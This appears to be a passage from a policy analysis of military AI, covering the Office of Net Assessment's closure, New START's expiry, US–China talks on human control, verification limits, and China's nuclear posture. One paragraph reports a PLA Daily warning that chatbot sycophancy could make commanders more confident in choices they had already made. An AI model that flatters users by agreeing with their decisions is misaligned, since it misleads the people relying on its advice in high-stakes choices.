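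Only part of ONA's work was stability planning. A careful comparison of two countries' forces can stop a scare like the missile gap, but ONA also looked for ways to win wars. It championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept that would open a war with China by disabling Chinese long-range radars. Chinese commanders who expect to lose their radars in the first hours have a reason to fire early. Closing ONA could have removed some destabilising ideas as well as useful warnings.

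Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported that the closure memo moved the civilian staff to other jobs, sent the military staff back to their services and ended the research contracts. The memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to propose how to rebuild the office to suit Hegseth's priorities.

ONA seems to have come back in a reduced form. On 24 October 2025 the *Washington Post* published "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites that story, adds that the budget is smaller but gives no figure. However, in August 2026 the Pentagon's own list of key officials still showed the office and the director's post as abolished. Both accounts could be right if the new office has no director of the old rank, but the office's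 return is less certain than its closure.

The criticism of ONA had merit. In a letter to Hegseth that February, Grassley (2025) complained that ONA had funded a workshop report tracing American "belligerency" partly to Scotch-Irish culture and a study of Vladimir Putin's brain and movements. When Grassley asked for a list of its contracts, ONA classified the whole list. Other critics thought it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats.

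Grassley's most serious charge was that ONA had not produced a net assessment since 2007, which he said its director had admitted in 2018. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that ONA did produce net assessments, but that they were highly classified. Grassley disputed this finding in the Senate (Congressional Record, 2022). Outsiders cannot settle the argument without seeing the assessments, and ONA was hard to defend because it kept even the titles of its contracts secret.

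There is no good evidence that competition over AI had any part in ONA's closure. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, spoke of pressing security challenges, accountability and efficiency. Grassley had been investigating ONA since 2019, and in January 2025 he personally advised Hegseth, then a nominee, to close it. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley claimed a saving of more than $20 million a year.

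Politics probably contributed to ONA's closure too. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from Singapore's RSIS, notes that the day after the closure, a Pentagon social media account accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". ONA had given contracts to Stefan Halper, an academic and an informant in the FBI's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

Rivalry with China was an argument for keeping ONA. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the period looked "a lot like the Cold War" and that the government was closing an office that had helped leaders through that conflict. RSIS also expected the closure to turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and raise the risk of miscalculation. That risk is plausible, because an official who misreads China's motives may respond to fear as if it were greed. But the intelligence agencies also study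 China, so the size of the loss depends on how much ONA told leaders that nobody else did.

### Arms-control staff and the end of New START

The United States has had no separate arms-control agency since 1999, when ACDA, which had opposed the MIRV tests, became part of the State Department. In July 2025 the department dismissed about 1,350 US-based staff. The same reorganisation merged its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus. The total does not show how many arms-control specialists left, and a merger can remove duplicated work. Still, one assistant secretary now covers two large subjects, and people who have negotiated or inspected under a treaty are hard to replace.

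New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. In their last full exchange of figures, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia 1,549. By then the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their forces.

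Most verification ended well before the treaty's limits expired. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired he said experts should work on a new and better one.

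Without limits, either country can add warheads fairly quickly. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines, or 56 in all. Reopening them would make room for up to 448 more warheads, at eight per missile. In its 2025 reconciliation act, Congress provided $62 million to convert tubes but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 2026.

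AI had little to do with the collapse of New START. Russia suspended the treaty during the war in Ukraine, citing American support for Kyiv, while many American officials wanted a new agreement to include China's growing arsenal. The loss still matters for military AI because the two governments now know less about each other's forces. An analyst who cannot check a rival's missile numbers is more likely to assume the worst, and a program trained on that analyst's estimates would repeat the mistake.

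### What the talks on military AI require

Governments have reached six main understandings on military AI since 2023. None of them obliges anyone to withdraw or redesign a weapon.

| Understanding | Who accepted it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Nothing in law; states promise good practice, such as testing |
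| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Nothing in law; humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Responsible-AI summit declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending, without the United States or China | Nothing in law; 20 principles |
| AI dialogue and safety channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Officials are to talk; no limits on weapons |
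| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Nothing in writing on military decisions |
| UN decision, 21 November 2026 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Experts are to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 |

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it say they will review weapons under the laws of war, test them throughout their life cycle, keep a way to switch them off and train the people who use them. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so the United States gave up little by endorsing the declaration. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left that out.

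Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons again when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments published their statement that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. The statement does not cover the software that warns a president of an attack, so a leader who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system would still meet its standard of human control.

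The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have attracted less support from the two leading powers each time. Both the United States and China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the next statement, in Seoul in 2024. Neither signed the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, which other governments adopted on the day New START expired.

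Direct talks between the United States and China have gone better. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) also reported an agreement to hold a regular dialogue. At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). A channel could help after an accident if the other side answers, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

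Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

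Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean approving each shot, being able to stop an attack, or choosing the area where a drone hunts for targets by itself. Directive 3000.09 already requires some form of human judgement, so the Pentagon could honour Bessent's version without changing any weapons. The agreement would be worth more if the two armed forces wrote down which of these meanings they accept.

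### The UN decision of November 2026

The broadest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. On 21 November 2026 they told a group of experts to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

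Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules, but the United States preferred voluntary rules and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate for binding rules.

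The wording changed only slightly. Under the 2023 mandate, which UNODA (2025) reproduces, the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. They can now write the instrument itself. They can also build on their final report, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations (2026).

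The working definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft, leaves out a lot of military AI. It describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which excludes a program like Maven that proposes targets for people to approve. An agreement that followed the draft would therefore have had no effect on how the United States chose its targets in Iran.

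Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it. The governments that want a treaty could negotiate one in another forum, as others did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would put moral pressure on other states, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one.

### How an autonomous-incidents agreement would work

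In 2021 Michael Horowitz, who later led the revision of Directive 3000.09, and Paul Scharre proposed a more modest agreement. It would set rules, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for encounters between rivals' autonomous craft.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement on 25 May 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty. Their navies had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 Soviet warships had scraped an American destroyer on two successive days. The agreement required captains to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered ships or aircraft, and officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or set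 a minimum distance between them.

Suppose an American uncrewed boat meets a Chinese patrol ship at night. Under an autonomous-incidents agreement, the boat would signal that it had no crew and was steering itself. Its software would follow published rules, such as keeping a kilometre away, never aiming a weapon at a ship that has not fired, and turning back if it lost contact with its operators. The Chinese captain would have the number of a duty officer who could recall the boat. If they collided anyway, both navies would bring their records to the next annual meeting.

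The captain would then have less reason to treat a software fault as the start of an attack. Encounters with uncrewed aircraft have already gone wrong. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. People were flying that drone by remote control, so Russia could at least assume someone had chosen its course.

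Opponents can also exploit published rules. If an uncrewed boat always turns away at one kilometre, a few fishing boats can herd it out of an area. The navies could keep some responses secret, but that would make the boat less predictable. A captain avoids collisions partly to protect the crew, and an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to protect. Its developers would have to build in that caution and test it, which would give the testing offices a clear standard to apply.

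Serious incidents became rarer after the 1972 agreement, but in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea. The United States and China have had voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. In August 2022 China suspended the regular talks on maritime safety to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. Talks under an agreement on autonomous craft could also be suspended, because a government can cancel a safety meeting to show its anger without giving up any weapons.

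### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

New START's inspectors counted objects that were large, expensive and hard to hide, but a limit on autonomous weapons would often be a limit on software. If an agreement banned drones from attacking without a person's approval, a country with 10,000 identical drones might secretly load forbidden software onto 1,000 of them. Inspectors who chose 30 drones at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered drones. But if the country could reload the approved software the night before the inspection, the inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every drone.

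Inspectors could ask to examine the code and training data instead, but a government would have good reason to refuse. Anyone who knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to hide them from it. The inspection might also reveal how well the drone works, which weak and strong countries alike would want to hide from their rivals.

A requirement for human control is even harder to check. Inspectors can confirm that a control room has an approval button, but they can't tell whether an operator in wartime will study each target or press the button every few seconds. Tamper-proof records could show after an attack how long the operator took. But governments would have to agree beforehand to keep and share these records, and few would want to hand over evidence of their own mistakes.

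Some useful agreements need little verification. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked without inspectors because a captain can see whether another ship is pointing its guns. The Biden–Xi statement is impossible to verify, since no government will open its nuclear command posts to a rival, but leaders have their own strong interest in keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. Limits are hardest to agree on when a country would gain from breaking them and could do so undetected, as with a ban on drones that choose their own targets.

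### Whether diplomacy shrank

Talks on military AI have grown along with the competition. Before 2023, the CCW was the only major forum where governments negotiated on autonomous weapons. They have since added the Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and a series of meetings between the American and Chinese leaders. The rivalry gave governments a reason to talk, as earlier rivalries did before the naval talks of 1912 and the hotline of 1963.

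According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes because governments had agreed to a shortened format and skipped the general debate. The meeting's length is a poor guide to how much governments are negotiating, because the real negotiating happens in expert talks, and the meeting scheduled two weeks of those on autonomous weapons for 2026.

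American willingness to accept limits alongside many other countries is a better measure, and it has fallen. The United States wrote the Political Declaration in 2023 but did not sign the A Coruña principles in 2026, although they were also non-binding and addressed many of the same issues. It voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025.

Competition over AI is a plausible cause. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. That fits the American preference for voluntary rules. But the Trump administration distrusts international bodies in general. In January 2026 it ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, many of which work on subjects unrelated to weapons, such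 as climate. It would probably have turned down some of these agreements even without an AI race.

The administration's talks with China also suggest that fear of falling behind was not the whole explanation, because that fear should have made Trump most reluctant to discuss limits with Xi. Instead, the administration was readier to bargain with its main rival than to sign a declaration with dozens of friendly countries. The rivalry has probably made binding rules on autonomous weapons harder to reach, but it has also given the two countries a reason to discuss military AI directly.

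## China's military AI and the risks a weaker nuclear power may take

Much of the American case for developing military AI quickly rests on what China is doing, but outsiders know far less about China's work than about the Pentagon's. China publishes nothing like GAO's audits or DOT&E's annual reports. China is also the weaker nuclear power, and a government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack may take risks with AI that a more secure government would refuse.

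### What the public record contains

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its plan to apply AI throughout warfare "intelligentisation". In 2022 Xi Jinping told a party congress to speed up work on "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (Yuan, 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). The PLA hopes to finish modernising by 2035.

The most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants from AI comes from its own tenders. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to predict unrest from news and social media, to detect American ships and submarines, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many of the contracts were small and gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

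These records show only what the PLA asked for. They leave out classified contracts, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to a working system. If one in ten did, the PLA gained about 900 systems, but if one in 100 did, only about 90. Other researchers will struggle to check the findings because the documents are no longer online.

Awarded contracts are slightly better evidence, since a supplier has been chosen to do the work. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where all three researchers work, examined 2,857 award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, but 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned firms or research institutes with defence ties. The PLA paraded uncrewed vehicles and combat aircraft in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize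 AI*. The parade proved that the vehicles exist, but not that they can find a target by themselves.

Nobody outside China has a reliable total for its spending on military AI. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers an estimate by a Washington consultancy in December 2026. The estimate is for military equipment, which includes warships and missiles, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence of how much China spends on AI.

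China's official statements on military AI are general. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans must keep control of all "relevant weapon systems" to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). China had used the first phrase in an arms-control white paper in November 2025. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that this wording is vaguer than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which specifically covered nuclear weapons. The newer wording might cover more weapons, but China has not said which ones are relevant.

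### Caution in Chinese military writing

Chinese specialists have written a good deal about how military AI could go wrong. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Several of the writers doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy systems, and some thought its standards and testing were too weak. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many also feared AI could make a conflict escalate quickly and uncontrollably, even to nuclear war.

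The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, takes a similar position. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that the article favored having humans plan and AI carry out the plan. In 2026 the newspaper warned that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, could make commanders more confident in choices they had already made, the South China Morning Post reported.

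Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the number of articles in the newspaper stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the newspaper has repeated this reassurance at about the same rate while its coverage has become much more enthusiastic about AI.

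*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, so its articles are evidence of official policy, not of what officers privately think. Xi has removed five of the six commission members he appointed in 2022, and by August 2026 only he and a career discipline inspector remained. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for an officer corps it considers weak. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests another motive, that AI could help leaders get around disloyal officers.

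"Human control" may therefore mean something different in Beijing from what foreigners hope. Saalman cites a study that expects a nuclear order to pass from the commission to the launch units, skipping the commands in between. Software that carried out Xi's order instantly would keep a human in control, but it would also remove from the process the officers who might notice that the order was based on a mistake.

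China has apparently never published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, with its requirements for testing and senior review. The PLA may still have such rules, since it keeps most of its regulations secret, and the specialists who complained about weak testing were evidently describing some kind of system. But without figures for staff, budgets or trials over time, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese testing has grown or shrunk. The arms race may or may not have crowded it out.

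### Why an insecure nuclear state might gamble

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, offers a theory of which governments will risk using AI in nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he notes that AI adds speed and endurance but makes systems somewhat less reliable. The extra speed is of little use to a government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack, because it can wait. It is much more useful to one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first half-hour, which therefore has more reason to accept an unreliable system.

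The second part of the theory is that trust in a technology tends to change as the technology ages. At first people expect too much of it. After some accidents and disappointments, they may expect too little, even though the technology has kept improving. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

Trusting automation too much or too little is dangerous. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other reliable evidence. Union generals in the American Civil War trusted new technology too little, and stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Officers who distrust good warning software may likewise ignore it when it correctly identifies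 a false alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear and overconfidence combine. Two leaders each receive a warning of a nuclear attack. Either leader would lose 100 by launching on a false alarm. By waiting through a real attack, the first leader, whose submarines would survive to retaliate, would lose only 5, while the second, whose whole force would be destroyed, would lose 100. To minimize expected loss, the first should launch only if the attack is more than 95 per cent likely to be real (100/(100 + 5)). For the second, the threshold is 50 per cent (100/(100 + 100)).

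Suppose this happens in a crisis in which both leaders already saw a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that day. Their software detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 50. A warning is therefore real only about a third of the time, and both leaders should wait. But if their officers believe the software raises a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 500, they will tell the leaders that the warning is 83 per cent likely to be real, and the insecure leader will launch while the secure one still waits.

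Horowitz adds that the type of government may matter. Dictators often distrust their own soldiers, so they may like machines that need fewer soldiers. But they also tend to dislike giving up control, which may make them wary of those machines. He expects the most dangerous period to come when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

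The Soviet Union had already automated part of its nuclear forces without machine learning. Most accounts say that Perimeter, a Cold War system, would try to contact the General Staff in Moscow if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

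Perimeter fits the theory, because it would appeal most to leaders who feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond. It might have made them more patient, since they could be sure of retaliating without launching on a doubtful warning. The danger was that the sensors and the link to Moscow might fail together, just as a crash at Thule could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber watching it. The United States also automated the delivery of a launch order, but a person had to start the process.

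In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. If he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to decide whether it was real.

Petrov's distrust was useful, and Horowitz accepts that slightly too much suspicion of warning software may be safer than perfect calibration. But the incident is weak evidence that keeping a human in the loop is enough. A different officer might have passed on the alarm, and an officer whose software had been right for ten years would find it harder to overrule the software than Petrov did.

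The best evidence for the theory from present-day Russia is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018. In principle, it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, an option the United States rejected for its new B-21. Horowitz notes that Poseidon's existence is disputed, and suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior to America's.

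That explanation stretches the theory a little. When Russia and the United States last exchanged figures under New START, Russia had slightly more deployed warheads, so by numbers alone it should feel secure. It may still fear American missile defences or an attack on its leaders. But analysts cannot infer that fear from Russia's work on Poseidon and then use it to explain Poseidon. They need separate evidence, such as how Russia bases its missiles or what its generals write about surviving an attack.

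### China's larger arsenal

China has had better reason to feel insecure. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), it had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620 and has built some 320 missile silos since 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at roughly 600. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

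Zhang, who uses Chinese-language sources, argues that China expanded its nuclear arsenal mainly because its leaders feared that American attacks and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate. Many people in Washington instead see the expansion as an attempt to match the American arsenal. The Chinese fear is understandable given how few warheads might survive a first strike. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 15 would have survived in 2019, compared with 31 today and 50 from an arsenal of 1,000. Defences able to stop 20 warheads would have stopped all the survivors in 2019, but would let 11 through today and 30 from the larger arsenal.

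On this reading, the build-up could make dangerous uses of AI less likely. A government with a secure second strike from silos and submarines has less need to rely on AI for one. This effect could take a while, though, because Zhang counts submarines among the limits of China's force. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over more than 7,200 kilometres, a distance too short to reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon thinks a longer-range missile has already replaced that type on patrol.

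The change in China's nuclear readiness is more worrying. The Pentagon says China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire its missiles before incoming ones landed. According to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*, the Stockholm institute SIPRI thinks China "may occasionally" now be putting warheads on high alert. Both practices leave less time to discover that a warning is false.

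AI could give a leader more time to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 12 minutes to confirm the launch, and an order needs 8 minutes to reach the silos. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in 5 minutes would allow 17 minutes. The extra time lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm if the leader uses it to look for an error, but it doesn't help if the software makes more errors than the officers did.

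There is little public evidence that China has done any of this. Yuan found information on AI in Chinese nuclear forces "hard to come by" and reports that Chinese analysts have fairly low trust in AI for nuclear command and worry about unexplained errors, corrupted data and decisions made too fast. Saalman lists technical, media and industry reports of AI in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms, bombers and the DF-26 missile. Few of these uses involve a decision to launch, which is a very different task from steering a missile.

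Chinese analysts also fear that AI will help the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts that finding a mobile missile is enough, because the attacker must also relay the missile's position and hit it before it moves. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search. Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that stability will hold, because nuclear powers protect, hide and duplicate their forces. If the leadership shares that view, China is a weaker example of an insecure state than the former size of its arsenal suggests.

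### Whether armed forces insist on weapons that work

The theory also gives reasons to doubt that a race will make everyone careless. Horowitz points out that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with large safety flaws does not work well, commanders like to control their weapons, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. The American armed forces have been slower to adopt AI because they fear they cannot fully test it.

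The argument is right about most ordinary weapons, and the caution in *PLA Daily* is consistent with it. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons, where ensuring that they fire when ordered can make it harder to ensure that they never fire by mistake. A government afraid of being disarmed may care more about being sure to fire, and by that standard Perimeter would have worked perfectly even if it had made an accidental war more likely. Armed forces also discover a drone's faults by using it, but they hope never to use a nuclear retaliation system, so its faults can stay hidden for decades.

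Chinese leaders who want a weapon to work may also not know whether it does. According to Lim, the Central Military Commission issued rules at the end of 2025 against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The commission evidently thinks that units misreport. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to report good news, and software trained on their reports would learn the exaggerations too. The problem should be smaller for programs that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

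Between 2018 and mid-2026, *PLA Daily* published some 340 articles linking AI to data quality, but Lim found none that connected bad data to fear of the purges. The editors may not see the connection, or they may be unable to print it. In either case, wanting weapons that work is less of a safeguard in an army where reporting a faulty one is dangerous.

There is even less evidence about Russia. Perimeter and Poseidon suggest that its leaders will consider automation the United States has avoided, but neither shows how carefully Russian engineers test AI. Chinese writing therefore gives some support to the reply to the race argument, Soviet practice is a partial counterexample, and there is almost no direct evidence from tests in either country.

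### American estimates and the cost of a mistake

American officials and researchers make several claims about China's speed, and some have much better evidence than others. The claim that China's forces are growing fast is well founded. Noury (2025) reports in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* that the Pentagon's latest annual report calls the build-up "historic", and the silos are visible from space. The tenders are also good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely with AI.

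CSET disputes the claim that China is ahead in *using* military AI, citing Chinese journal articles whose authors mostly thought that America was in front. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick adds that China depends on foreign chips and may lack enough skilled staff. These findings are partly out of date, since the articles are from 2022 or earlier and both countries' AI has improved enormously. In 2026 Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that China was further along than most observers assumed, but it could still be behind America.

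Donald Trump claims in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Chinese military writers constantly say the opposite, but no outsider can check what the PLA does, so it is unknown whether the claim is true.

Each side may be overestimating the other. Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that Americans worry that China is catching up, while people in China worry that they are behind and that the gap may be widening. The race models suggest that believing China has nearly caught up could encourage Americans to cut corners, even if the belief is false.

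If the United States overestimates China, it may give up testing its military AI to protect a lead that was never in danger, just as it once bought missiles to close a missile gap that did not exist. It may also buy more missile defences and more weapons for attacking China's nuclear forces. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on those purchases, so the United States could help create the threat it had wrongly assumed. The purchases would also make China less secure, giving it more reason to risk relying on automated warning.

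Underestimating China could be just as dangerous. In its tenders, the PLA particularly emphasizes software for finding American ships and submarines. If that software works and the US Navy does not know it, the navy could lose ships in the first days of a war over Taiwan, and American leaders might discover in a crisis that their submarines are easier to find than they thought.

The sensible response to both risks is to distinguish between what China has requested, bought, fielded and used in exercises, and to fund the analysts who can do this. The expense is small compared with the harm from either mistake. Probasco and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of open sources for this reason, though the PLA's old tenders have gone offline and the Pentagon has closed or downgraded the office that used to make long-range comparisons.

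Some precautions are worth taking whichever estimate is right. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking steps towards nuclear use. The United States could build them into its own systems without knowing how advanced China's are. Persuading an insecure state to do the same would be harder, because a firebreak might also delay a deliberate launch.
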